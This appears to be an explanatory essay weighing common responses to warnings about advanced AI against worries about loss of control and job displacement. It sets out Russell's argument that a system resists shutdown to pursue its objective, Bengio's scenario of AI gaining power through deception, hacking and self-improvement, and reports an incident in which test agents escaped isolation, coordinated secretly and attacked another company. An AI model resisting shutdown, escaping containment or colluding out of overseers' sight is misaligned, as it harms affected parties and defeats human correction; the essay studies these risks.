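# Common responses to warnings about advanced AI, and how well they answer the worries about control and jobs

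## What the responses are and which worries they answer

People who hear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may escape human control, or may take over most paid work, often answer with one of a few short arguments. They say that machines will never surpass us in everything, that we can always switch them off, that earlier technologies turned out well, that nobody knows what will happen, or that it is too early or too late to worry. Researchers, company heads and well-known writers have all used such arguments, some of which are older than the computer industry.

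Concern about machines and work goes back at least to the weavers of the early industrial period. Concern about control appeared as early as 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler wrote that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. It reached a wide public after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and public figures signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In these debates, artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all of them.

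### The two worries

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system that acts against their interests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, gives one of the best-known arguments that it could happen, and the argument has four steps:

1. **Capability.** Developers build systems that are better than people at achieving objectives in the real world.
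2. **Mismatch.** The objective that guides such a system differs from what people want, because nobody knows how to write down everything that people care about.
3. **Resistance.** A machine that someone has switched off cannot achieve its objective, so a good plan for almost any objective includes staying on. (The general thesis, that very different goals give an agent the same sub-goals, goes by the name of instrumental convergence.)
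4. **Failure of correction.** Because the system is so capable, its resistance succeeds.

This mismatch does not depend on malice or consciousness. Russell illustrates it with the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which their designers set to maximise the chance that a user clicks. Such an algorithm can raise its score by finding out what each user likes and showing more of it. It can also change users so that their tastes become more predictable, which makes it easier to choose items they will click. Russell also blames this mechanism for a good deal of recent political history, a far more contestable claim than the mechanism itself. The example still shows how an objective can miss what its designers wanted, even in a system of very modest intelligence.

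Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, has objected that doomsday scenarios depend on a long sequence of contingencies, any one of which could fail and prevent the disaster. He is right that the four steps form such a chain. If, for illustration, each step has a probability of 80 per cent once the earlier steps have happened, the chance of all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. A good reason to cut one of those figures to 40 per cent would lower the total to about 20 per cent. Doubt about a step therefore reduces the risk in proportion, but the risk falls to zero only if a step is shown to be impossible.

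There is also more than one chain that could lead to loss of control. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of objections that also records Shermer's remark, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) points out that somebody might build a dangerous system on purpose. The mismatch between the system's goals and everyone else's would then be deliberate. He thinks this is close to undeniable, and it is hard to deny that it is at least possible. But like every other route to loss of control, it depends on the system's capability, so a successful objection to that step would achieve the most.

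Job disruption means lost jobs, lower wages or forced changes of occupation that result when AI does work that people used to be paid for. The argument for expecting it is that machines will become able to do the tasks employers pay people to do, and to do them more cheaply, so employers will adopt them. New work for people would then appear more slowly than the old work disappears, pay less, or require skills that the displaced workers do not have. The speed of the change matters as much as its direction, because a change that a labour market could absorb over two generations may do great harm in ten years.

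Software that does exactly what its owners want can still replace a payroll department, and people could lose control of an AI system even in an economy with full employment. An argument that settles one worry may therefore leave the other unanswered. People also sometimes use one worry as a reason to set the other aside. Yampolskiy lists reasons people give for not working on the safety of future AGI, including the claim that present problems such as technological unemployment should come first.

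### Five kinds of response

A stock response is a short, often repeated argument against worrying about advanced AI or doing anything about it. Being short and familiar does not make an argument wrong. The term excludes much serious scepticism, such as a long technical argument that a particular method of building AI will stop improving.

*Dismissal* means denying that there is anything to answer, on the grounds that the capability is impossible or the warning is not serious. For example, the panel of AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI, wrote in its report on life in 2030 that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), complains that the panel offered no argument or evidence for this. He also reads the sentence as a flat claim of impossibility,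 which slightly overstates it, since the panel wrote "probably".

In *reassurance*, the speaker accepts the claims about AI's capability but says that people, firms or institutions will keep the outcome safe. One example is "We can always just switch it off", which Russell thinks may be the most common response of all among AI researchers. In an *appeal to progress*, the speaker infers a good outcome from the record of earlier technologies. Russell has encountered one such argument, that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, so superhuman AI is no cause for concern.

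An *appeal to uncertainty* is the argument that, because we don't know the future, we have no reason to worry or act now. The survey *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) attributes such a view to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who it says considers the future too uncertain for worries about advanced AI to deserve much consideration. *Fatalism* is the view that worry or action is pointless because nobody can change the outcome any longer. Some people who take the danger very seriously hold this view. Some of them have read published results on the theoretical limits of containing or verifying AI systems, and conclude that safety research is wasted effort. Yampolskiy, who has himself worked on such limits, replies that whether anyone can solve the control problem is still an open question.

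Some responses fall between these kinds. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker has offered reassurance, arguing that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" will deal with any serious risk from AI. But on Russell's account, Pinker goes on to dismiss the warning by concluding that calling attention to the risks is inappropriate and counterproductive. Russell compares this to saying that nobody need call an ambulance after an accident because somebody will call one. The comparison is a fair objection to Pinker's conclusion, but it doesn't weaken his reassurance, since a society might well have a working culture of safety in which people like Russell raise the alarm and others respond.

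"It is too early to worry" is also hard to classify. Ng once compared concern about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Someone who says this assumes that the danger is far off, which is different from calling superintelligence impossible and not quite a plea of ignorance.

### Earlier attempts to sort the responses

People began sorting such arguments soon after the first computers were built. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) went through nine objections to the idea that machines could think. One group, the "arguments from various disabilities", consists of claims that a machine will never do some particular thing. People who hold the second objection on his list, which he called "heads in the sand", think the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so they hope and believe that machines cannot think.

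Turing observed that people seldom put the argument so openly, though he thought it affected most of those who considered the matter at all. He wrote that people like to believe humanity is superior to the rest of creation, and would like it best if that superiority were necessary, because humanity could then never lose its commanding position. He expected the feeling to be strongest in intellectuals, who value thinking more than others do. He did not think the argument substantial enough to need refuting. "Consolation would be more appropriate", he wrote, and he suggested that it might be found in the transmigration of souls.

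The joke's logical point is that an outcome is no less likely for being dreadful, so the objection gives no evidence about what machines can do. The objection also concedes more than most modern responses do, because a person who finds thinking machines too dreadful to contemplate already agrees with the warning about the consequences. Turing's list was about whether machines can think, not about job losses or loss of control. His diagnosis of the motive is also only a conjecture, and a person with that motive may still have good arguments.

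In a passage that Yampolskiy reproduces, Russell describes three ways that technical audiences answer with a "but" when they first hear about AI risk. The first is denial that the problem could be real. The second is deflection, in which listeners accept that the problem is real but say we should not try to solve it, because it is insoluble, other things matter more, or it is best not to mention it. The third is the instant solution, in which listeners ask why we don't just do this or that.

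In *Human Compatible*, Russell cites Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, as an example of deflection. Zuckerberg said that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis of the sick. Russell answers that nobody would be building AI without the prospect of benefits, and that failing to manage the risks would mean losing those benefits, much as nuclear accidents cut short the growth of nuclear power. The instant solutions he discusses include switching the machine off, sealing it in a box where it can only answer questions, merging with it, and leaving out human-like goals. He does not dismiss all of these. At a workshop in 2018, the organisers asked participants what they would do if they knew superintelligence would arrive within ten years. Russell said he would try to persuade developers to build question-answering systems instead of general-purpose agents,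 which is a version of the box.

One response to both worries is that people and machines will work in teams, so AI threatens neither employment nor humanity. Russell calls this a common refrain in the corporate world and quotes David Kenny, then an executive at IBM, who told the United States Congress that valuable AI systems augment human intelligence and do not replace workers. Russell grants that a cynic would call this public relations, but he thinks the idea helps slightly, because a team works only if its members share objectives, and the original problem is getting machines to share ours. This point about control doesn't settle the worry about jobs, since a team of one person and several machines could share objectives and still employ fewer people than the office it replaced.

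Yampolskiy cast the net wider. His taxonomy of 2021 names 35 objections, with room for more, under six headings:

- *Priorities*: the danger is too far off, or something else matters more.
- *Technical issues*: superintelligence is impossible, AI is just a tool, we can turn it off. This is the largest group, with 13 entries.
- *AI safety*: nobody can do useful safety work yet, or AI can never be safe.
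- *Ethics*: a superintelligence would be benevolent, or the smarter beings deserve to win.
- *Bias*: most AI researchers are not worried, or talk of danger threatens funding. Turing's "heads in the sand" appears here.
- *Miscellaneous*: the problem will solve itself, or regulation will take care of it.

The list is useful for its coverage but flawed as a way of judging arguments, because its headings mix the subject of an objection with an opinion about the objector. Putting "Most AI researchers are not worried" under "bias" does not settle whether the claim is true or whether it is good evidence. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy go further in their 2023 survey. They sort objections by the type of mistaken thinking involved, which assumes that each one is a mistake. Russell and Yampolskiy are both committed to the view that the danger is real, and are partly listing their opponents.

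The last classification comes from research on climate change. *Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) identifies 12 arguments that people use to justify doing little about climate change while accepting that it is happening. It groups them by which of four questions the speaker answers with a no.

| Question | Group | Arguments in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Is it our responsibility to act? | Redirect responsibility | Individuals should act; others emit more; others will take advantage if we go first |
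| Are transformative changes necessary? | Push non-transformative solutions | Technology will fix it; fossil fuels are part of the solution; we already lead the way; voluntary measures are enough |
| Is action desirable, given the costs? | Emphasise the downsides | It will hurt the poor; it will ruin living standards; policy must wait until everyone accepts it |
| Is it still possible to succeed? | Surrender | Society cannot change; it is already too late |

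Similar versions of several of these arguments appear in the AI debate. Zuckerberg emphasises the downsides of caution when he points to safer cars, and the fatalist surrenders. A developer who fears that safety work will let less careful rivals get ahead has much the same complaint as a country that will not cut emissions before its neighbours do. The climate work is also more cautious than the AI surveys about what a bad argument implies. Lamb and colleagues note that these arguments often contain partial truths and that people may offer them in good faith, and they decline to attribute motives. Lamb (2020), in *How ‘discourses of delay’ are used to slow climate action*, adds that the arguments would probably not work without a grain of truth. Lamb and colleagues drew their first list from their own expert judgement and then refined it with legislative testimony and news reports, so it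 cannot show how common each argument is.

The comparison with climate fails in an important respect, because climate science rests on measured warming and nobody has measured a superintelligence. The measurements let Lamb and colleagues treat the existence of the problem as settled and outright denial as a separate matter. Yampolskiy relies heavily on the climate parallel and defines denial of AI risk as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus, but he means mainly the consensus among researchers who work on AI safety. Other experts have disagreed, including a 2009 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which he himself quotes and which was sceptical overall about any large-scale loss of control. He also concedes that "scepticism" is a fairer word than "denial" for doubts about future systems, since the evidence is weaker and no one can test a system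 that does not exist.

There is more to observe now than in 2021. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it had been testing in an isolated environment had reached the internet and hacked another company, Hugging Face. This is direct evidence that present systems can act outside the limits their developers set, but it doesn't measure what a far more capable system would do or whether people could stop it. Similarly, researchers can study AI's present effects on jobs, but the large effects forecast for the future are still disputed. So a person who denies that the problem exists may be wrong, but there is no long record of measurements to establish this, as there is for climate change.

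### Three questions to put to a response

A test of the responses has to allow for the possibility that they are right. We can do this by asking which step of the worry the speaker denies, whether the denial is true, and whether the conclusion would follow if the denial were true.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that reconstructs opposing views on AI risk premise by premise, sets out the investor Marc Andreessen's case against the warnings. He holds that claims without testable hypotheses are closer to religion than to science. He also argues that the warnings are contradictory because, on his account, they describe machines able to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule derails them. He concludes that talk of existential risk is unfounded speculation.

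The complaint about testability does not dispute any of the four steps. If correct, it would show that the argument as a whole is not established science, but not that the outcome is impossible or that a careful person should give it no weight. Critics who allege a contradiction object more specifically to the mismatch of goals. They say that a machine clever enough to defeat humanity would surely understand what people had meant. Russell answers a similar point from the roboticist Rodney Brooks by separating what a system knows from what it pursues. A system may correctly predict that its plan will cause people trouble, while nothing in its objective gives any weight to that trouble. If that combination is possible, there is no contradiction. Only evidence about real systems can settle how often real training methods produce it.

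Other responses pass the second question but fail the third. Russell has heard researchers argue that concerns about superintelligence are overblown because intelligence is a physical quantity and no physical quantity can be infinite. But even if intelligence has a limit, that limit might be far above human ability, and the worry requires only that machines become much more intelligent than us.

The third question can also have different answers for the two worries. If superintelligence were impossible, the most extreme forms of loss of control would be too. Job disruption would still be possible, because a machine can do one person's job at a lower price without outdoing the best humans at everything. The conclusion can also vary, since some speakers mean that the bad outcome will not happen and others mean that nobody should act on it yet. A premise may support one of these conclusions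 without supporting the other.

The table below sets the commonest responses against the two worries. Its entries record what a speaker usually means to deny.

| Response | Kind | Against loss of control, the speaker denies | Against job disruption, the speaker denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It will never be better than humans in every way" | Dismissal | That machines will be capable enough | That machines can do the whole of people's work |
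| "It is only a tool, and we can switch it off" | Reassurance | That machines will have goals of their own, or that people will fail to stop them | That machines will replace workers instead of helping them |
| "Past technologies turned out well" | Appeal to progress | That the outcome will be bad, whatever the steps | That the outcome will be bad, whatever the steps |
| "New jobs have always replaced the old ones" | Appeal to progress | Nothing | That new work will appear too slowly |
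| "There will always be work for people, and my job is safe" | Reassurance | Nothing | That machines can do, or customers will accept them for, every kind of work |
| "Nobody knows what will happen" | Appeal to uncertainty | That anyone can be confident enough in the steps to act | That anyone can be confident enough in the forecasts to act |
| "It is too early to worry" | Between dismissal and appeal to uncertainty | That capable systems will arrive soon | That large effects on work will arrive soon |
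| "It is too late to worry" | Fatalism | That anyone can still prevent it | That anyone can still prevent it |
| "It is hype and a distraction" | Dismissal | That the warning is serious | That AI can do what its sellers claim |

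## "It will never be better than humans in every way"

This claim is literally true if people stay better than every machine at even one thing, such as comforting a frightened child. It therefore rules out little, and people who offer it in reply to a warning usually mean something stronger. Some mean that machines cannot match human thought even in principle. Some mean that intelligence consists of so many separate abilities that nothing could lead in all of them. Others mean only that today's AI methods will stop short of human ability.

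### Can machines match people in principle?

The most rigorous argument for a permanent limit comes from mathematical logic. Turing proved that no digital computer, even one with unlimited memory, can always determine from a description of another machine whether that machine will ever answer "yes" to any question. For some of these descriptions, it will answer wrongly or never answer. People who use this theorem against AI infer that every machine has a limitation that human minds lack.

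Turing replied that nobody had proved that human minds escape the theorem's limits. He added that people often answer questions wrongly too, and that when one machine fails a question, another may get it right. The theorem also concerns a very particular kind of question, about machines closely related to the one answering. Nobody has shown that running a company, designing a weapon or doing the accounts requires answering such questions.

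The technology writer Kevin Kelly gave a more physical argument in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He grants that all computers are equivalent if they have unlimited memory and time, but no real computer has either. He concludes that two systems made of very different materials will not think alike at the same speed. He argues that truly human-like thought would need something close to living human tissue, and that making it would cost more than having a baby.

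This may be right about machines that think as people do, but a machine can outperform people without thinking like them. Kelly himself supplies an example: engineers achieved flight with propellers and fixed wings, which no bird has. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, draws the same distinction in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He writes that AI lacks "true" intelligence if that means the human way of being intelligent, but that the danger depends on how good a system is at solving problems.

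Kelly also asks why humans might not already be at the maximum of possible intelligence. Chess gives one reason to doubt that they are. People long treated it as a high point of human intellect, yet even the best human player is far from the limit. Magnus Carlsen is widely thought to be the greatest human player in history. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better than he does, and concludes that humans in general are bad at chess.

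Other activities leave less room to outperform people. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, collected objections to the standard argument for AI risk in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022). She notes that nobody can beat a competent person at noughts and crosses, and that AI probably cannot forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, because the weather is chaotic. Still, no known principle keeps machines below human ability in every area. Grace guesses that there is a lot of room above human ability in the areas that matter, but calls it an open question.

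### Intelligence as many abilities

Kelly's main argument is that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, and that each kind of mind has its own mixture. He thinks people instead picture intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, that runs from small animals through ordinary people to geniuses, with AI about to move off the top. But nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus on such a scale. A squirrel remembers the positions of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, but is dim in other respects.

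He then borrows a rule from engineering that a designer cannot make one device the best at everything, because improving it for one purpose makes it worse for another. He concludes that a general-purpose mind will be worse than specialised minds at their own specialities. Machines will exceed us in many respects, he argues, but "no one entity will do all we do better". He compares this with industry, which in two centuries has produced machines that outdo the human body at every feat of strength and speed, but no single machine that beats an average person at everything that person does.

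Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, support the trade-off with the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method works best for every problem. They also argue that if a system spreads a finite amount of energy for learning over infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* similarly predicts that AI will combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others, and will sometimes mix brilliant insight with errors that few people would make. A writer in the magazine Persuasion goes further, arguing that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty, and that comparing machines with people is therefore pointless.

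One person or machine can be better than another on every dimension of an ability, however many there are. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives the example of playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting. Every professional centre fielder is far better at it than the reply's author, because they are better at each component. A reader objected in the comments that we know and can measure the components of playing centre field, but may not know those of intelligence. That is a good objection to anyone who claims to have measured total superiority. But we can still compare a machine and a person task by task, and the worries about control and jobs depend only on such comparisons.

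The trade-off argument shows that a specialised machine will beat a general machine with the same resources, but it doesn't show that people will. People are a compromise too, with brains that use less power than most old light bulbs. A general machine with far more energy and memory might lose to specialised machines at every task and still beat us at all of them. A theorem about infinitely many tasks also doesn't rule out a machine that beats us at the finite number humans can do. Goldfeder and colleagues insist that evolution made people specialists in a narrow range of skills. If they are right, a machine would have fewer skills to surpass than it seems.

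They use their argument to propose a goal for the field, not to reassure anyone. The goal is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", by which they mean AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people can do, and can also do useful things that people cannot. They expect specialisation to be the better way to get there.

The emphasis on "one entity" also matters less than it seems, because an employer can buy several machines and the operator of an AI system can connect several specialised models. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy respond similarly to the view that intelligence is just a messy bundle of rules of thumb, arguing that a machine that had mastered the whole bundle would still be dangerous. It would be dangerous only if its goals also conflicted with ours, but the messiness of the bundle would not protect us.

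Kelly is more cautious than some people who repeat his conclusion. He calls superhuman AI a myth, but he puts its probability above zero, says he could be wrong, and supports efforts to build AI whose values match ours.

### Will today's methods get there?

LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. His argument is about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn largely by predicting how a text continues. In a lecture in Paris on 16 September 2026, he said they were very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence. The French magazine Alliancy reported the lecture in *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

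He supports this with a calculation, set out in Kiến Thức's *"Bố già AI" bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*. A typical LLM learns from about 20 trillion tokens, or word fragments, which at about 3 bytes each make 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes per second. That makes roughly 115 terabytes, which the Vietnamese news site rounds to nearly 100. Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* gives his estimate that a person reading twelve hours a day would need 400,000 years to get through the training text of a somewhat larger model. Yet a small child has taken in more raw data than the typical model, nearly all of it from the physical world.

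LeCun concludes that text contains too little information to teach a system how the world works. The Spanish technology site also quotes him as saying that an LLM has enormous memory and retrieval ability but does not invent new solutions. More text may not help for long, since the research institute Epoch AI estimates that developers could run out of good public text between 2026 and 2032. LeCun instead proposes a system that builds an internal model of its surroundings and predicts how they will change.

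LeCun's calculation is weaker than the conclusion he draws from it. Bytes measure the volume of data, not how much anyone can learn from it, and much of what a child sees barely changes from one second to the next. Children who are blind from birth learn to reason without any of this visual data. Developers also train their models by having them practise tasks, so the supply of text does not determine how capable the models can become. But LeCun has a good case that language leaves something out, because robots are still far behind chatbots.

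Even if LeCun's argument is entirely right, it does not support the word "never", because it rules out only one route and he is working on another. In an undated CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio remarks that progress has exceeded what he and his colleagues expected and that some people are still "in denial". That phrase does not describe LeCun's published view, which includes superhuman AI as a goal.

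The limits of LLMs are only one reason LeCun is calm about the danger. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with AI agents, because he blames badly designed test environments and considers such incidents entirely preventable. How reassuring this is depends on how well people can contain these systems.

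### Lists of things machines will never do

Anyone defending this claim needs an example of something AI will never do better than humans, and people have suggested many. Under the heading "arguments from various disabilities", Turing collected claims that a machine would never be kind or funny, know right from wrong, fall in love, make a mistake, learn from experience, enjoy strawberries and cream, use words properly or do something really new. He wrote that people usually gave no support for such claims, and he suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen. Those machines were ugly, had very little memory and did one narrow job each, so people assumed that all machines must be like that. He compared these people to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

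Turing's replies to particular claims about what machines can't do vary in seriousness. He thought one could perhaps build a machine that enjoyed strawberries and cream, but that it would be idiotic to try. He said a machine could easily make mistakes, and one programmed to pass for human would make them on purpose in arithmetic. He answered the complaint that a machine can never take us by surprise by saying that machines often surprised him, because nobody sees at once everything that follows from what they know.

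Some items on the list can be tested, such as whether a machine learns from experience or uses words properly, and present systems do both to a considerable degree. Nobody knows how to test others, such as whether a machine has fallen in love. Turing noticed that many of these objections were really about consciousness, and it may never be possible to refute such objections. But they don't answer the worries about control and jobs. As Bengio argues, a system's capabilities and goals could make it dangerous whether or not it was conscious. An employer can also use software to process invoices whether or not it feels anything.

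Turing also wrote that when a machine does acquire one of the missing abilities, people are unimpressed once the method is explained, because any method a machine uses must be mechanical and therefore seems "rather base". Kelly sees the same habit and says that we keep redefining AI to make it harder, so it always remains in the future. Chess is the standard example, and the survey by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy records the objection that computers mastered it by brute force and not by general cognition.

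Changing the test is sometimes reasonable. People once expected that a machine able to play chess would be able to do a great deal else. When it couldn't, they rightly concluded that chess was a poor measure of general ability. The writer in Persuasion makes a similar, fair point that a machine that passes the bar exam has shown mainly that it can recall the law, and lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. But if a critic chooses a new test only after a machine has passed the old one, and will do the same next time, no result could ever count against the claim. How the machine succeeds also makes little difference to the worries about control and jobs, since it can beat people even by brute force.

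### The record of 2025 and 2026

The fairest tests of the habit are those that critics or neutral bodies designed to be hard for machines before anyone knew the result. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.50 per cent, according to the revised version of its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation later reported scores of 30.16 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (*Claude Opus 5*, July 2026) and 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026).

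GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the test that same day. The difference came from the harness, the software that surrounds a model during a test and controls, among other things, how it keeps track of its earlier work. The higher-scoring run used tracking features that OpenAI had designed, and the foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the figure to compare with other models. The lower figure is the better measure of what the model can do by itself. The higher one is also relevant to the worries about control and jobs, because companies deploy models with such software. But a harness that suits one set of puzzles may not help with other tasks.

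FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard, research-level mathematics problems. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared that it was no longer useful as a measure. Between the two scores, Epoch issued a corrected set after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, so the later test was slightly different, with 43 problems in this tier instead of 50. Errors on that scale cast doubt on small differences between models, but they could hardly explain a rise from 5 to 97 per cent.

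METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses a scale that is easier to relate to work. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts this figure at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In the spring of 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

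METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its current tasks give no reliable measurements above 16 hours, so this scale can't show how much better the latest models are. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. A model that succeeds only half the time is also less reliable than most employers would accept from a member of staff.

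Kelly wrote in 2017 that there was no evidence, by any measure, that machine intelligence was growing exponentially. Since 2024, METR's figure has doubled every 89 days by its own January estimate, and about every four months by later ones. The figure measures software tasks, not intelligence as a whole, so Kelly could still say that intelligence has no single scale. But at least one ability that people pay for has grown exponentially.

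The largest claim so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis together with Claude, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). The hypothesis is about where a certain function equals zero, and mathematicians have tried to prove it since the nineteenth century. Other mathematicians need to check a claim of this size carefully before it can be accepted as a proof. Two days after the announcement, without waiting for those checks, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived.

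In NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), LeCun answered that we still have no car that can drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive with 20 hours of practice. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. Some readers replied that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that self-driving cars already carry passengers.

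LeCun is right to disagree with Musk, because one proof, however remarkable, does not make a system superintelligent. He has also long stressed the physical world, so he did not invent this test for the occasion. But he earlier complained that LLMs only retrieve solutions and do not invent them. A valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be strong evidence against that complaint, depending on how much of the proof was Claude's work, even if robots still could not clear a table.

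### Which abilities matter for control

To escape human control, a system would have to get round the people who are trying to correct it. It would not have to drive well. Bengio mentions persuasion, deception and hacking as ways in which a system could gain power over its surroundings, and he argues that one ability would be enough to bring the others within reach, namely matching the best humans at AI research. His argument has four steps:

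1. Training a model is a large job, but once it is done a company can run a great many copies at the same time. Millions of people already use a single model in parallel.
2. One system with the ability of a top AI researcher would therefore supply hundreds of thousands of researchers who never stop working, possibly all inside one company.
3. They would build more capable AI, which would speed up the research again, and might reach superintelligence in a matter of months.
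4. Abilities that were missing at the start would follow. Robotics lags behind now, for example, but the same system could do research on robotics.

If this is right, the stock response could be true when the process begins and false a year later, and anyone who relied on it would have been looking at the wrong abilities.

Published tests suggest that AI systems have not reached Bengio's threshold. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", but people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that it completed successfully (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone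 on the road to self-improving AI*, September 2026). The systems seem better at carrying out research than at judging which results are worth having, and a top researcher has to do both well.

Kelly raises a deeper objection to Bengio's third step. He rejects what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody can work out how a cell ages just by reading everything ever published and thinking hard about it, because that also takes experiments, which can go no faster than the cells themselves. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than ours would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. He applies this to AI too, since inventing better minds requires data and trial and error.

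This is a serious reason to doubt that medicine or physics would leap ahead in an afternoon. It is a weaker reason to doubt rapid progress in AI research, where experiments run on computers and do not depend on anything growing. But those experiments require a great deal of computing power, and Bengio's argument assumes a large increase in researchers without a matching increase in chips. The speed of his scenario may depend mainly on how much a larger workforce could achieve with the same chips.

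Grace doubts that individual intelligence gives anyone much power. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water while Bob orders drinks from across the ocean, because of the societies they live in. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. So we should not expect a machine somewhat cleverer than a person to outdo a whole society. It would also lack things that people use to gain power, such as legal rights, allies, a reputation for being trustworthy, and money of its own, since its owners would collect the pay for its work.

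These obstacles are real and would slow a single clever machine considerably. But Bengio's argument is about hundreds of thousands of copies, roughly the size of the workforce Grace has in mind. Grace herself thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing what humanity has written and at coordinating with one another, and that they might take power in the long run. She and Bengio disagree mainly about how well many copies could work together and how much access people would give them.

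The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some evidence on both points. METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They did this without bodies or legal standing. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked of them, in badly built enclosures. That explains how they got out, but it does not make their lack of physical skills a safeguard. However, the attack involved far fewer resources than a society has, and OpenAI was able to contain the agents.

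An AI's lack of physical skills is a better safeguard against extinction than against loss of control. A system that runs in data centres depends on people to maintain power stations, make chips and replace broken parts, so it would destroy its own support if it harmed everyone before robots could do this work. Bengio in effect accepts this point, since he attributes the incentive to get rid of humanity to systems that control robots and so no longer need humans. Loss of control could happen without robots, because people could keep the power stations running, for wages or because someone had deceived them, even when they could no longer correct or stop the system that benefits.

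### Nine tasks out of ten

AI can eliminate jobs without being better than humans at everything. Suppose ten workers each divide their time equally among ten tasks, and together they make ten units of a product. AI then takes over nine of the tasks completely, but people remain better at the tenth, so the stock response is still true. Each worker can now spend the whole day on the tenth task and produce ten times as much, so the ten workers could make a hundred units. The product becomes cheaper and customers want more of it. If demand only triples, to thirty units, three workers are enough and the other seven lose their jobs.

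In general, if AI takes over a share *a* of the working time and demand grows by a factor *D*, the number of workers needed is 10 × *D* × (1 − *a*). The table below keeps demand at three times its old level and varies the number of tasks AI takes over.

| Tasks AI takes over | Output per worker | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 2 times as much | 15 |
| 7 of 10 | 3.3 times as much | 9 |
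| 9 of 10 | 10 times as much | 3 |
| 10 of 10 | No workers | 0 |

People are still better than machines at something in each of the first three rows, yet the firm hires five more workers in one of them and dismisses seven in another. In this example, the firm keeps all ten workers only if demand grows at least as fast as output per worker. The best argument for optimism about such a firm is therefore that customers will buy enough to keep up, and the fact that machines cannot do some task does not support that claim.

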